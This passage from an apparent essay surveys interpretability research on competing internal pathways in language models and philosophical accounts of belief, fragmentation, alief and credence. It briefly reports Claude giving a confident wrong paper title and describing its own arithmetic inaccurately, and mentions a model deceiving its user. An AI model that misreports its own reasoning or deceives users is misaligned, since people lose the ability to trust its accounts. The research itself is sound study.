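Replacing the 35 most suppressive components together (28 heads and 7 MLP layers) pushed the right answer down as much as replacing all 1,057. Some of the other 1,022 push the answer down a little and others push it up, and their effects roughly cancel. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 needed 36 and 34 components, although they have many more in total.

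The 35 components don't all work the same way. The strongest head, L18H9, lowers the right answer's odds by a factor of about 2.3 and puts 57% of its attention on the banned word. Head L31H27, which ranks twelfth, lowers the odds by a factor of about 1.15 and puts 0.04% of its attention there. L19H13 attends to the banned word more than L31H27 does and has more suppressive weights, yet it isn't among the 35. The top ten heads do tend to make whatever word they attend to less likely, as copy suppression heads do, but the researchers could not fully work out how any of the suppressing heads finds the banned word.

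These measurements compare the components' direct contributions to the output, so they don't show whether "California" was ever ahead in the middle of the network. The suppressing heads attend more to the banned word when it is the right answer than when it is irrelevant, which suggests that earlier layers may have already begun to favour it. Applying a lens to each layer on the same prompts would show whether "California" was ever ahead.

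## Do rival answers arise when nothing in the prompt is false?

In the iPhone and Warsaw prompts, a false sentence supplies one of the two answers. Rival answers can also come from the weights alone, for instance if the training text contained two incompatible versions of the same fact.

### A contradiction planted in training

*Where Knowledge Collides* reports an experiment in which researchers deliberately planted such contradictions. They invented 2,000 people and wrote a short biography of each, using random strings as the names of universities and employers. For 1,000 of them, they added an altered biography with a different university or employer. Niels Cavalli, for example, studied at the University of Ukopnwm in the original and at the University of Ohfgrgr in the altered version. They then continued training GPT-2 XL, OPT-2.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B on all 3,000 biographies,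 and trained a comparison copy of each model on only the original biographies.

The test prompt repeats a biography up to the words "University of" and mentions neither university, so both answers have to come from the weights. Each model gave the altered answer on about half of the 1,000 prompts.

That could mean that a model was certain of one version for some people and of the other version for the rest. To find out, the researchers used the logit lens to measure the entropy of the prediction after each layer:

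$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and 1 bit when two tokens have half each. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, entropy fell similarly in both copies until layer 40. It then kept falling towards 0 in the comparison copy but rose towards 1 in the copy with contradictions. The other three models showed a similar pattern. So the uncertainty seems to exist within single forward passes, at least on average.

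The researchers' entropy measurements don't fully support their conclusion that the model commits to an answer early and encounters the conflicting knowledge only in the final layers. Entropy measures how concentrated a prediction is, not which token it favours, so low entropy at layer 39 needn't mean that the model had settled on one of the two universities. The lens can also miss information that is not yet in the format of an answer, such as the user's opinion in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

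Interventions gave more direct evidence that the two answers compete. The researchers took the prompts on which a model gave the altered answer and tried to switch the model to the original answer. Replacing one attention block's output with the comparison copy's switched 21% of the answers in GPT-2 XL and 59% to 67% in the other models. The most effective block was always near the end of the network.

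They then used logit attribution to find the 30 individual heads that contributed most to each answer on each prompt. Some heads contributed strongly to both answers, perhaps because they promote universities in general, as Chughtai and colleagues' relation heads promote countries. Excluding these left an average of 7 to 14 specialised heads per prompt. The table shows how often zeroing the heads that favoured the altered answer made the model give the original one.

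| Model | All 30 heads, invented people | Specialised heads, invented people | Specialised heads, real subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 64.6% | 66.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 84.0% | 40.9% |
| OPT-2.7B | 47.6% | 99.4% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.5% | 81.7% | 20.3% |

Damage to the model can't explain the results for invented people. The biographies included 25 universities and 32 companies, so a model that picked one at random would give the original answer about 4% of the time for universities and 3% for companies. So on most of these prompts, the weights still supplied the original answer during the forward pass that produced the altered one. This meets the definition of rival answers, though the prompts contained no false statements.

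The researchers also used Li and colleagues' run-twice method to amplify the specialised heads that favoured the original answer. This switched at least 97% of the answers about invented people. Some of this success was to be expected, because the researchers had chosen those heads for raising the original answer on the same prompt.

The last column comes from DynamicQA, a dataset about real subjects. The researchers planted these contradictions too, by training the models on passages with a replaced fact. But many of the subjects had probably appeared in the models' original training data, which the researchers could not control. Fewer specialised heads remained on these prompts, and interventions worked less well.

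The researchers also looked for a general circuit that resolves conflicts. They took the heads that were among the top contributors on at least half of the prompts and replaced their outputs with those from the comparison copy. Depending on the model, this switched 5% to 52% of answers about invented people and 3% to 29% of answers about real subjects. They suggest that separate circuits retrieve the two versions and that the prompt activates one more strongly. They don't consider this conclusive because their search for a shared circuit was coarse and they mostly didn't examine MLP layers.

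### Judging a statement without first recalling the answer

A model might also contradict itself because it uses different components to state a fact and to judge whether a statement of that fact is true. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports that Anthropic's Claude models use one mechanism for the fact that bananas are yellow and another to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true, and that the two aren't connected.

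In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model answered "Yes" to the prompt "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when they changed "yellow" to "red". They expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the stated colour, but found no clear evidence that it did.

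Instead, they found two groups of attention heads that link the colour word to "banana". Concordance heads attend to "banana" more strongly when the colour fits, and discordance heads attend to it more strongly when the colour doesn't fit. To see why, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to describe the vector at each position as a sum of features. Before normalisation, a head's attention score is a product of the vectors at two positions, so it splits into one term for each pair of features:

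$$\text{score} \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, \left(u_i^\top W v_j\right)$$

Here $a_i$ and $u_i$ are the strength and direction of feature $i$ at the colour word, $b_j$ and $v_j$ are the strength and direction of feature $j$ at "banana", and $W$ is a matrix fixed by the head's weights. The terms that pair yellow with banana raised the score of the concordance heads and lowered that of the discordance heads, while the terms that pair red with banana did the reverse.

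Kamath and colleagues tested this by strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the input to these heads, while leaving the word "yellow" in the prompt. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head could also reverse the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" took a stronger intervention than the reverse, perhaps because several concordance heads each test a different aspect of a statement.

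The same heads responded to "18+5=23?". The model seemed to detect that 18 and 23 are five apart without first computing 23. *The Validation Gap* (2025) reports related "consistency heads" in four small open models. These heads attend strongly when the digits of a worked result match, or fail to match, the digits of the final answer. This check could miss an error that appears in both places. Patching a few of these heads made all four models better at detecting such errors.

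The banana experiment shows that the model can judge a statement about a banana's colour without explicitly recalling the colour. It doesn't show that recall and judgement are unconnected, because it compares a true statement with a false one rather than comparing judging a statement with completing "The color of a banana is". The heads that judge the statement read features of "banana" that recall may also use, and their weights must already encode which colours go with bananas.

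If the two tasks use different components, a model could answer "yellow" when asked what colour bananas are and "No" when asked whether they are yellow. The two answers would not need to compete within either forward pass, since each pass could favour its own answer throughout.

### Parallel routes to one answer

Finding two routes to an answer doesn't show that they compete. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced several cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated its MLP layers with about 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, and mapped how the features influence one another on a given prompt. They then tested the map by altering groups of features in the real model. They report that the method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present only successful cases.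 These examples therefore show that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is.

One case is the sum 36 + 59. Some features estimate the total, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. Others work out the last digit. Among these, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither route alone determines the answer, but together they give the right one, 95, because it is the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

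The last-digit feature also appears in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year, 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers swapped this feature for one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The decade stayed the same, as we'd expect if another route supplies it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, notes that when someone asks Claude how it added 36 and 59, it describes the school method of carrying the 1, so the model's own description is a poor guide to which routes it used.

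Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model reaches "Austin" in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut that doesn't go through Texas. Both routes lead to the same answer, so they can reinforce each other rather than compete.

The researchers tested the two-step route by suppressing the "Texas" features and activating "California" features instead. The model then answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so any shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" should still have been active. The intervention turned two routes that had agreed into rivals, and the shortcut was too weak to keep "Austin" ahead.

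### A refusal that is on by default

Competition can also involve a refusal. When Lindsey and colleagues asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologised and said it could find no record of him as a sports figure. Given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, it continued with "Pickleball". In ordinary text, the next word is likely to be a sport even if the writer and the reader have never heard of the person.

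Lindsey and colleagues explain the apology with a circuit that works as follows:

1. A group of "can't answer" features pushes the model to say that it lacks information. Features that are active in almost any chat activate this group, so refusal is the default.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, also by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. Features related to sport push the model to name a sport. For Batkin, the push towards refusal is stronger.
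4. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit both the "can't answer" and the "unknown name" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they inhibited these features on the Jordan prompt, it sometimes gave replies like "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse to answer about Jordan. The interventions that worked had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, and the researchers say they have probably found only part of the mechanism.

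The circuit can produce a confident wrong answer when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact requested. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't co-write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it said it couldn't confidently name one. Some of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers strongly inhibited these features, the model eventually refused to answer.

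A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Let $d$ be the default push towards refusal, $k$ the inhibition from a familiar name, and $a$ the push towards the best available answer. The model answers if

$$a > d - k$$

Suppose $d$ is 6. For Batkin, $k$ is 0 and $a$ is 3, because the model can only guess his sport, so it refuses. For Jordan, $k$ is 5 and $a$ is 8, so it answers. For Karpathy, $k$ is 4 and $a$ is 3. The guess is no stronger than it was for Batkin, but the refusal, $d - k$, has fallen to 2, so the model gives its guess. In this picture, the person's fame weakens the refusal, and nothing tests whether Karpathy wrote the paper.

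Anthropic writes that such misfires can occur when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The Karpathy example doesn't fit that description well, since the researchers explain the guess by the model's knowledge that he works on deep learning. That knowledge makes the wrong answer plausible. The losing response was an admission that the model didn't know, and the evidence doesn't show that the model had stored the title of one of Karpathy's papers and suppressed it.

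### How routes change from cooperating to competing

The two routes used for addition cooperate, because the answer needs both. The two routes to "Austin" reinforce each other because they support the same word. The planted universities compete, as do the refusal and the guess about Batkin. But these relations hold for a particular prompt, and changing the input can change them.

Recall and copying are the simplest example. They support the same answer when the first sentence of the iPhone prompt is true and different answers when it is false, although each mechanism works the same way in both cases.

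Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which the same features help produce the right answer and also push the model towards a wrong one. The model correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with "27". Features for adding 4 and 5 push it to say "9", which would be correct if the expression ended after the addition, but they also activate later features that use the 9 to reach 27. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, favour the multiplication.

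## What must an internal state do to count as a belief?

Researchers can describe how GPT-2 small completes the iPhone prompt without using the word "belief". Whether the model believes that Apple developed the iPhone is a separate question that depends partly on what a belief is. Philosophers have given three main accounts of belief, which can lead to different answers for the same network.

### Three accounts of belief

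On a representational account, someone believes that it is raining if they have an inner state that means "it is raining" and functions as a belief. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, hold a view of this kind, on which beliefs are stored mental representations and a representation counts as a belief because of its functional role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. They set few requirements for this role: the state must be capable of being true or false, perception must be able to cause it, and the thinker must be able to draw inferences with it. To test for a belief, a researcher looks inside the system for a state that meets these requirements, and two states with conflicting contents could both meet them.

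On a dispositional account, believing something means tending to act and react in certain ways across many situations. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, argues that someone who agrees that the working poor deserve as much respect as the well paid must also "walk the walk" to fully believe it. Someone who agrees but is rude to cleaners may be somewhere in between believing and not believing.

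On an interpretive account, associated mainly with Daniel Dennett, a system has whatever beliefs figure in the best explanation of its behaviour. Dennett treats beliefs as abstractions, like a centre of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity helps explain why the chair tips over, but it isn't a physical part of the chair. An interpreter can therefore justify attributing a belief by showing that it makes the system's behaviour easier to predict and understand, without finding the belief inside the system.

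Suppose a model completes "iPhone was developed by" with "Apple", but with "Google" when a false sentence comes first. A representationalist would look for a stored link between the iPhone and Apple and check whether it is still active in the second case. A dispositionalist would consider the model's answers to many prompts and might conclude that it only half believes that Apple developed the iPhone. An interpreter might explain both answers by supposing that the model believes Apple developed the iPhone but is continuing a text whose writer claims otherwise, in which case the answer "Google" is no evidence against the belief.

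The losing pathway therefore matters in its own right only on the representational account. On the other two, the model can still count as having a belief about Apple, but that would be because of the prompts on which "Apple" wins.

Some critics think language models cannot have beliefs on any account of belief, because they only predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that a system's goal doesn't determine how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and humans came to track the truth in some domains as a by-product. Tracking the truth might likewise help a model predict text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the critics' inference the redescription fallacy.

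Other philosophers think the case for belief is already strong. According to Millière and Buckner, Cappelen and Dever argue that chatbots answer questions, and that answering a question involves having beliefs and intentions. Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, they find strong evidence that language models represent the world internally, but leave open whether the models' outputs are stable enough to show dispositions to act. Fouilhé and colleagues changed most of Qwen3-14B's answers by rephrasing the end of the prompt, and this kind of instability makes the question hard to settle.

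### How a state can be wrong

Representational accounts need to explain what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another. According to Millière and Buckner, many theories agree that the state must reliably carry information about the thing and that the system must use that information in later processing. Researchers test the first condition with a probe and the second by changing the state and observing the output.

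These conditions don't yet allow for mistakes. Suppose flies, and occasionally bees, trigger a certain state in a frog's brain. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. Philosophers usually solve this by appealing to the state's function, which is what evolution selected it to detect. Training can play the same role in a neural network.

It's hard to say what a copying head represents. Training favoured induction heads because text often repeats itself, so a head that makes "Google" more likely after a false sentence about a phone is doing what training selected it to do. "Google" is the wrong answer, but it's not clear that the head has made a mistake about phones.

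Millière and Buckner report an argument by Mollo and Millière that training on human preferences can give internal states the function of tracking the world, because it rewards factual accuracy. Much of the evidence about competing pathways comes from GPT-2 and the base Pythia models, which never had this training. If the argument is right, there is less reason to think that these models' internal states represent facts about the world than that a chat model's do.

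### Four conditions for a belief in a language model

Herrmann and Levinstein propose a more specific test. They note that a model is hard to judge by its behaviour alone. Paying people for accurate forecasts gives them a reason to report their real confidence, but a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Researchers can, however, inspect and alter every activation in a model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that marks statements as true or false, and they set four conditions for calling it belief-like. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

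The first condition is accuracy. The state should usually be right about things the model has had a good chance to learn, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. A state meets this condition if its values for true statements about settled facts, such as which country Paris is in, are clearly separate from its values for false ones.

A good score on one dataset can be misleading, however. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that seemed to detect truth accurately, but their data contained no negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently detected something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

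The second condition is coherence, which means that the readings for related statements should fit together. If the state expresses degrees of confidence, they should at least roughly obey the rules of probability, such as

$$P(\text{not } A) = 1 - P(A)$$

A state is coherent only if the probabilities it gives to a statement and its negation add up to 1. Giving 0.9 to "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" and 0.1 to its negation is coherent, while giving 0.9 and 0.7 is not. Coherence also covers rewording, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same probability. Herrmann and Levinstein rephrased sentences with negations and found that two published probing methods gave inconsistent results, although Burns and colleagues had trained one of them to look for coherence. Many other properties are coherent too, such as whether most Westerners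 believe a statement, so coherence alone can't identify what the model believes.

Uniformity, the third condition, requires the same method of reading the state to work across subjects. A state passes if a single direction in the model's activations separates true from false statements about both cities and plants. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction could differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against uniformity. The memory head that Yu and colleagues found in Pythia-1.4b would also fail, since it mostly supplied geographical words and didn't help on other topics.

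The last condition, use, is that the model relies on the state when it produces its output. Marks and Tegmark tested this by asking a model whether a statement was true and altering the activations that seemed to encode its truth. A state meets the condition if such changes systematically damage the model's answers, and fails it if a probe can read the state but erasing it has no effect.

It is harder to test whether a model uses a belief than whether it uses a grammatical feature. If a researcher changes a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the next verb should change from "are" to "is". The effect of changing a belief depends on what else the model is doing. A model that deceives its user also needs to know the truth, so the same belief could lead an honest model and a deceptive one to give opposite answers.

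These conditions suit a state that marks whole statements as true or false, but the pathways in the iPhone contest raise and lower the scores of single words. The concordance heads that Kamath and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku are closer to what Herrmann and Levinstein describe, because they respond to whether a stated colour fits a banana. The heads would still have to work across many subjects to meet the uniformity condition.

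### One mind with several bodies of belief

People often hold beliefs that contradict one another, so a contradiction between two states is no reason to deny that both are beliefs. In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), the philosopher David Lewis recalled that he had once believed that the railway tracks in Princeton ran roughly north–south, that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. The first two beliefs imply that the tracks and the street were at least 50 degrees apart, so the three could not all be true.

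Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, argues that it is a mistake to give Lewis a single inconsistent set of beliefs, because a person in his position doesn't walk around as if the town had an impossible shape. In Egan's version of the story, Lewis points north at right angles to the street when he is on Nassau Street, and along the tracks when he is on the train. Each habit fits a consistent map, one with the street and the tracks both running east–west and the other with both running north–south. Lewis wrote that his beliefs appeared "now as one consistent corpus, now as another". Philosophers call this view fragmentation.

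A standard model gives each person a single credence function $P$, which assigns a degree of belief to every statement. Egan considers replacing it with a set of pairs

$$\{(P_1, k_1),\ (P_2, k_2),\ \ldots\}$$

where each $P_i$ is consistent and $k_i$ specifies when, and for which behaviour, the person relies on it. In *Seeing and believing* (2008), he had already argued that people have several separate systems of belief, which drive different parts of their behaviour in different contexts.

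Robert Stalnaker reached a similar view in *Inquiry* (1984) from a puzzle about logic. He modelled a belief state as the set of possible situations that a person has not ruled out. On this model, anyone who believes P and also believes that P implies Q automatically believes Q. People often miss such consequences, and Stalnaker suggested that this is partly because their beliefs belong to separate states that they haven't brought together. Egan gives the example of a friend who, when a power cut turned off the television, went upstairs to check email on a computer. The friend knew that computers need electricity, but didn't use that knowledge when deciding what to do.

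Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe such cases with access tables, which list the information a person can use in each kind of situation. Their character Jack can't name the person who lives in apartment 23-H, but if someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she lives there. His table includes that information in the row for questions that supply her name, but not in the row for questions that supply the apartment number.

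A similar table would describe Qwen3-14B, which usually gave the true capital after a false statement if the prompt ended with an "Of course" sentence, but never if it ended with a question. The information was in the model both times, but it appeared in the answer only with the first ending.

If such a table gives every prompt its own row, it just lists the model's answers, and no possible behaviour could show that the model lacks beliefs. Elga and Rayo want rows narrow enough to capture the differences in behaviour but broad enough to give a reasonably systematic description. A row might usefully cover prompts that present the fact as common knowledge, but not just one sentence about Poland.

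Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, goes further and argues that fragments don't correspond to anything psychological in the contexts where philosophers usually invoke them. Elga and Rayo can accept part of this, because they don't expect the rows of a table to match components of the mind. Researchers can check for such components in language models. One example is the partly separate sets of heads behind the two versions of a planted biography.

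### Alief

Tamar Gendler introduced the term "alief" in 2008 for states that resemble beliefs but fall short of them. One of her examples is the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon. Visitors believe it will hold them, or they wouldn't step onto it, but many still tremble and hesitate. Gendler explains the trembling with an alief, which links the sight of the drop, the fear and the urge to retreat by association, so that the sight automatically brings on the other two. Unlike a belief, an alief doesn't have to change when the person gets better evidence.

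Like an alief, copying by an induction head is automatic and doesn't depend on whether the repeated statement was true. Alief also fits the timing of the iPhone contest better than Lewis's maps do, because the visitor's belief and alief affect the same step at the same moment. But Gendler's aliefs include a feeling, and nothing in the research on these circuits suggests that copying involves one.

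The losing answer isn't automatically an alief. In GPT-2 small, copying usually wins, so the state most like an alief produces the output. The recalled answer might also come from an association that doesn't respond to evidence.

Philosophers also disagree about whether automatic responses fall short of belief. Gendler discussed implicit bias, such as an automatic association between a group of people and a stereotype, as another example of alief. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think these biases are more likely to be beliefs. They suggest that people may store many copies of the same belief, so correcting one copy in a training session leaves the others intact. This would explain why interventions against bias often wear off. On their account, a state can be automatic and hard to change and still be a belief.

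### Two answers at the same moment

In most of these examples, only one fragment is active at a time. Lewis relies on one map on Nassau Street and another on the train, and what Jack remembers depends on which question he hears. This fits a language model that gives different answers to different prompts, but it fits the iPhone contest poorly, because there both pathways contribute to the same token position in a single forward pass. An access table has one row for that situation, and if each row contains one credence function, the two answers can't belong to separate bodies of belief.

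Egan does allow two fragments to be active at once. In his example, adapted from Stalnaker, a chess player named Ron plays expertly while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice. To explain this, we need one set of beliefs for Ron's moves and another for his advice, but the two sets guide different actions. For Ron to resemble the iPhone contest, both sets would have to guide the same move and favour different squares for the same piece.

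A pathway may also be too small a part of the model to be a fragment. Each of Lewis's maps could guide many different actions, from pointing north to finding the station. In Pythia-2.8b, a subject head promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks which country he comes from. This is one contribution to an answer, and it is hard to see how it could guide such a range of actions.

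Othello-GPT, a small model trained on records of moves in the board game Othello, gives a clearer case. Millière and Buckner report that it seems to predict legal moves by adding up the results of many independent local rules, some of which conflict. If two rules give different results for a square, it seems wrong to say that the model has two opinions about it, because it combines the results of these sometimes mistaken rules into one verdict.

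It therefore matters whether we are asking about the whole system or a part of it. Dispositional and interpretive accounts attribute beliefs to whole systems, so on these accounts a model might believe that Apple developed the iPhone without any single component representing that fact. Herrmann and Levinstein likewise allow that a model could track truth piecemeal, and so have beliefs in some sense, without a single belief-like representation. On a representational account, a belief can depend on the state of one part, but the whole system still has the belief. A state inside one head would count as a belief only if the rest of the model used it in the right way.

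Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory offers a reply to the objection about timing, because it treats fragments as real stores of information, two of which can be active together. Part of their evidence comes from a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert. Participants read reports about a warehouse fire, one of which mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where it started. The next report retracted this. When asked later why the fire had been so intense or what had caused the toxic fumes, 90% of those who saw the correction still mentioned these materials in some of their answers, although more than 90% remembered the correction. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that the participants believed both claims, because they relied on both in their reasoning. However, participants used the two claims to answer different questions, so the experiment shows that contradictory beliefs can coexist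 but not that they can compete over one answer.

When two conflicting fragments are active at once, Bendaña and Mandelbaum expect them to merge into one consistent fragment, which involves deleting, deactivating or setting aside the weaker belief. They admit this principle is speculative. In a footnote, they suggest that the fragments might instead synchronise but keep their contents, and may diverge again later.

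A language model's weights don't change when it answers a prompt, so nothing deletes or isolates the weaker pathway, and the two pathways compete again the next time the prompt appears. A defender of rival beliefs could still compare this to a merge, with two beliefs briefly active together before the output settles the conflict. But because the weaker pathway remains, the possibility in the footnote is a better match, although Bendaña and Mandelbaum don't develop it.

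They also suggest that a human fragment stays dormant until something triggers a search for it, and that this is why contradictory beliefs are seldom active together. A transformer runs every head and MLP layer on every forward pass, so any two pathways that respond to a prompt will do so in the same pass. Simultaneous conflict may therefore be much more common in these models than in people.

This answers the objection about timing but not the one about size. Bendaña and Mandelbaum credit participants with a belief in the oil paint mainly because the participants used that information to answer several different questions. We could apply the same test to a recalled answer that loses to copying. If the model says that Google developed the iPhone but, in the same reply, names Cupertino as the developer's headquarters, then the link between the iPhone and Apple affects more than the score of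 one word.

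## Is a split output probability a degree of belief or an unresolved contest?

Suppose a model gives "Google" a probability of 60% and "Apple" 40% after some version of the iPhone prompt. The 60% might measure how strongly the model believes that Google developed the iPhone, or it might be the net result of strong, opposing effects from copying and recall.

### What a credence is

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and write it as a number between 0 and 1. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring it by the bets a person would accept. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if Google developed the iPhone and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks 60p is a fair price for the ticket, whether buying or selling, has a credence of 0.6 that Google developed the iPhone.

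The prices must also be consistent with each other. A person who would pay 60p for that ticket, and another 60p for one that pays £1 if Google did *not* develop the iPhone, spends £1.20 and gets £1 back whichever is true. To rule out such guaranteed losses, the two prices must add up to £1, and credences in general must obey the rules of probability.

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) distinguish two ways of understanding credences, or degrees of belief. Behaviourists treat a credence as a mathematical summary of an agent's choices, while mentalists treat it as a real mental state that helps to cause those choices. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models must mean the mentalist kind, because these researchers rarely cite the models' choices as evidence. They rely instead on the confidence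 a model reports, how often it repeats an answer, or the probabilities it outputs.

The softmax function makes the probabilities in any single output add up to 1, so we can test coherence only by comparing outputs on different prompts, such as a statement and its negation.

### Other reasons for a spread-out prediction

A model that knows every city in Poland will spread its probability widely after "Name a city in Poland". Facts that change over time can also spread the probability. For example, the training text names several British prime ministers, each correctly for its date. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) predicts that such facts, and disputable ones, will produce conflict within a model's memory.

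A model can also split its probability among different wordings of the same answer. Imagine that it answers "Apple" 30% of the time, "Apple Inc." 20%, "the company Apple" 10% and "Google" 40%. Counted as four separate answers, these have an entropy of about 1.85 bits, and "Google" comes first. Grouped by meaning, they are a 60 to 40 split in favour of Apple, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. Researchers call the entropy of the grouped answers semantic entropy. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* uses it to measure conflict within memory, and concludes that researchers need new measures of that conflict. High semantic entropy can be hard to interpret because the question may have several right answers, the model may have stored two contradictory ones, or it may know nothing about the subject and be guessing.

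Then there is doubt about what the prompt asks for. After "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google", a reader might wonder whether to state the fact or carry on in the same vein. Let $q$ be the probability of the second reading. Then

$$P(\text{Google}) = q \cdot P(\text{Google} \mid \text{carry on}) + (1-q) \cdot P(\text{Google} \mid \text{state the fact})$$

If someone carrying on would always write "Google" and someone stating the fact never would, a value of 0.6 for $q$ gives "Google" a probability of exactly 60%. The split then expresses uncertainty about the task, with none about who developed the iPhone.

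### Two models that both give 60%

Setting those complications aside, suppose there are two models, A and B. In model A, copying adds 3.0 to the log-odds of "Google" over "Apple", recall subtracts 2.0, and copy suppression, which lowers the score of a word the model is about to repeat, subtracts another 0.6. The total is 0.4, which gives odds of $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5, so "Google" gets 60% and "Apple" 40%. Model B has one weak source that adds 0.4 for "Google" and nothing else that favours either company, so it gives the same 60/40 split.

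Removing copying from model A also removes the suppression, because there is no longer a copied word to suppress. Only recall is left, at −2.0, so "Apple" gets 88%. Removing model B's only source leaves an even split, so there was no comparable push towards "Apple" behind its 60%.

The contest in A does not show that only B has a credence. Two jurors can both be 60% sure that a defendant is guilty, one because a strong prosecution witness slightly outweighs a strong defence witness, the other because of a single vague clue. Both have credences, but those credences would change differently if a witness turned out to be lying.

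### How a contest could be a way of weighing evidence

The best argument for reading A's output as a credence starts from the arithmetic. Adding to a logit multiplies the odds, and a reasoner with independent pieces of evidence also multiplies odds. Bayes' theorem says that the odds of a hypothesis after seeing the evidence are the odds before, times the ratio of how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true to how probable it is if it is false. With two independent pieces of evidence $E_1$ and $E_2$, and taking logarithms,

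$$\log \frac{P(G \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(A \mid E_1, E_2)} = \log \frac{P(G)}{P(A)} + \log \frac{P(E_1 \mid G)}{P(E_1 \mid A)} + \log \frac{P(E_2 \mid G)}{P(E_2 \mid A)}$$

where $G$ is the hypothesis that Google developed the iPhone and $A$ that Apple did. Model A's sum has this form. Recall supplies starting odds of about 7.4 to 1 for Apple. Copying, reduced by suppression, adds 2.4 for Google, which multiplies Google's odds by 11. A reasoner who started with the same odds, and thought the first sentence 11 times as likely to name Google if Google really was the developer, would also end up at 60%.

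Some behaviour fits this picture. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models how a language model moves from one hypothesis or persona to another as the prompt supplies more examples and as researchers steer its activations. The log-odds of the new hypothesis are

$$a \cdot m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $m$ is the strength of the steering, $b$ the starting log-odds, $N$ the amount of context, and $a$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the data. If $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, each further example counts for less than the last. With $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, the hypothesis draws level after 16 examples, and steering that adds 2 brings that down to 4. The paper reports that the formula is highly predictive of the joint effect of examples and steering.

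A sum of log-odds isn't by itself a sign of reasoning, because a copying head adds to the log-odds of a nonsense token as readily as it adds to those of "Google". The sum amounts to weighing evidence only if the size of each contribution tracks how reliable its source is. Copying should contribute 3.0 when the sentence comes from a good source, and much less when it comes from a bad one.

### Whether contributions track reliability

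Output probabilities most clearly fail to track evidence when a claim is repeated. Stating a false capital twice made the Pythia models tested by Fouilhé and colleagues strongly favour it, even though repetition adds no independent evidence. Bae and colleagues report that their Llama 3 models tended to rely more on memory when the prompt added a statement endorsing the false claim, although an endorsement should, if anything, make the claim more credible.

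The evidence from wording is harder to classify. When the prompt ended with "Of course" instead of a question, Qwen3-14B went back to giving the capitals it had learned in training. The false sentence was no more or less reliable than before, so a credence about Poland should not have changed, although a credence about what the writer wanted could reasonably have changed a lot.

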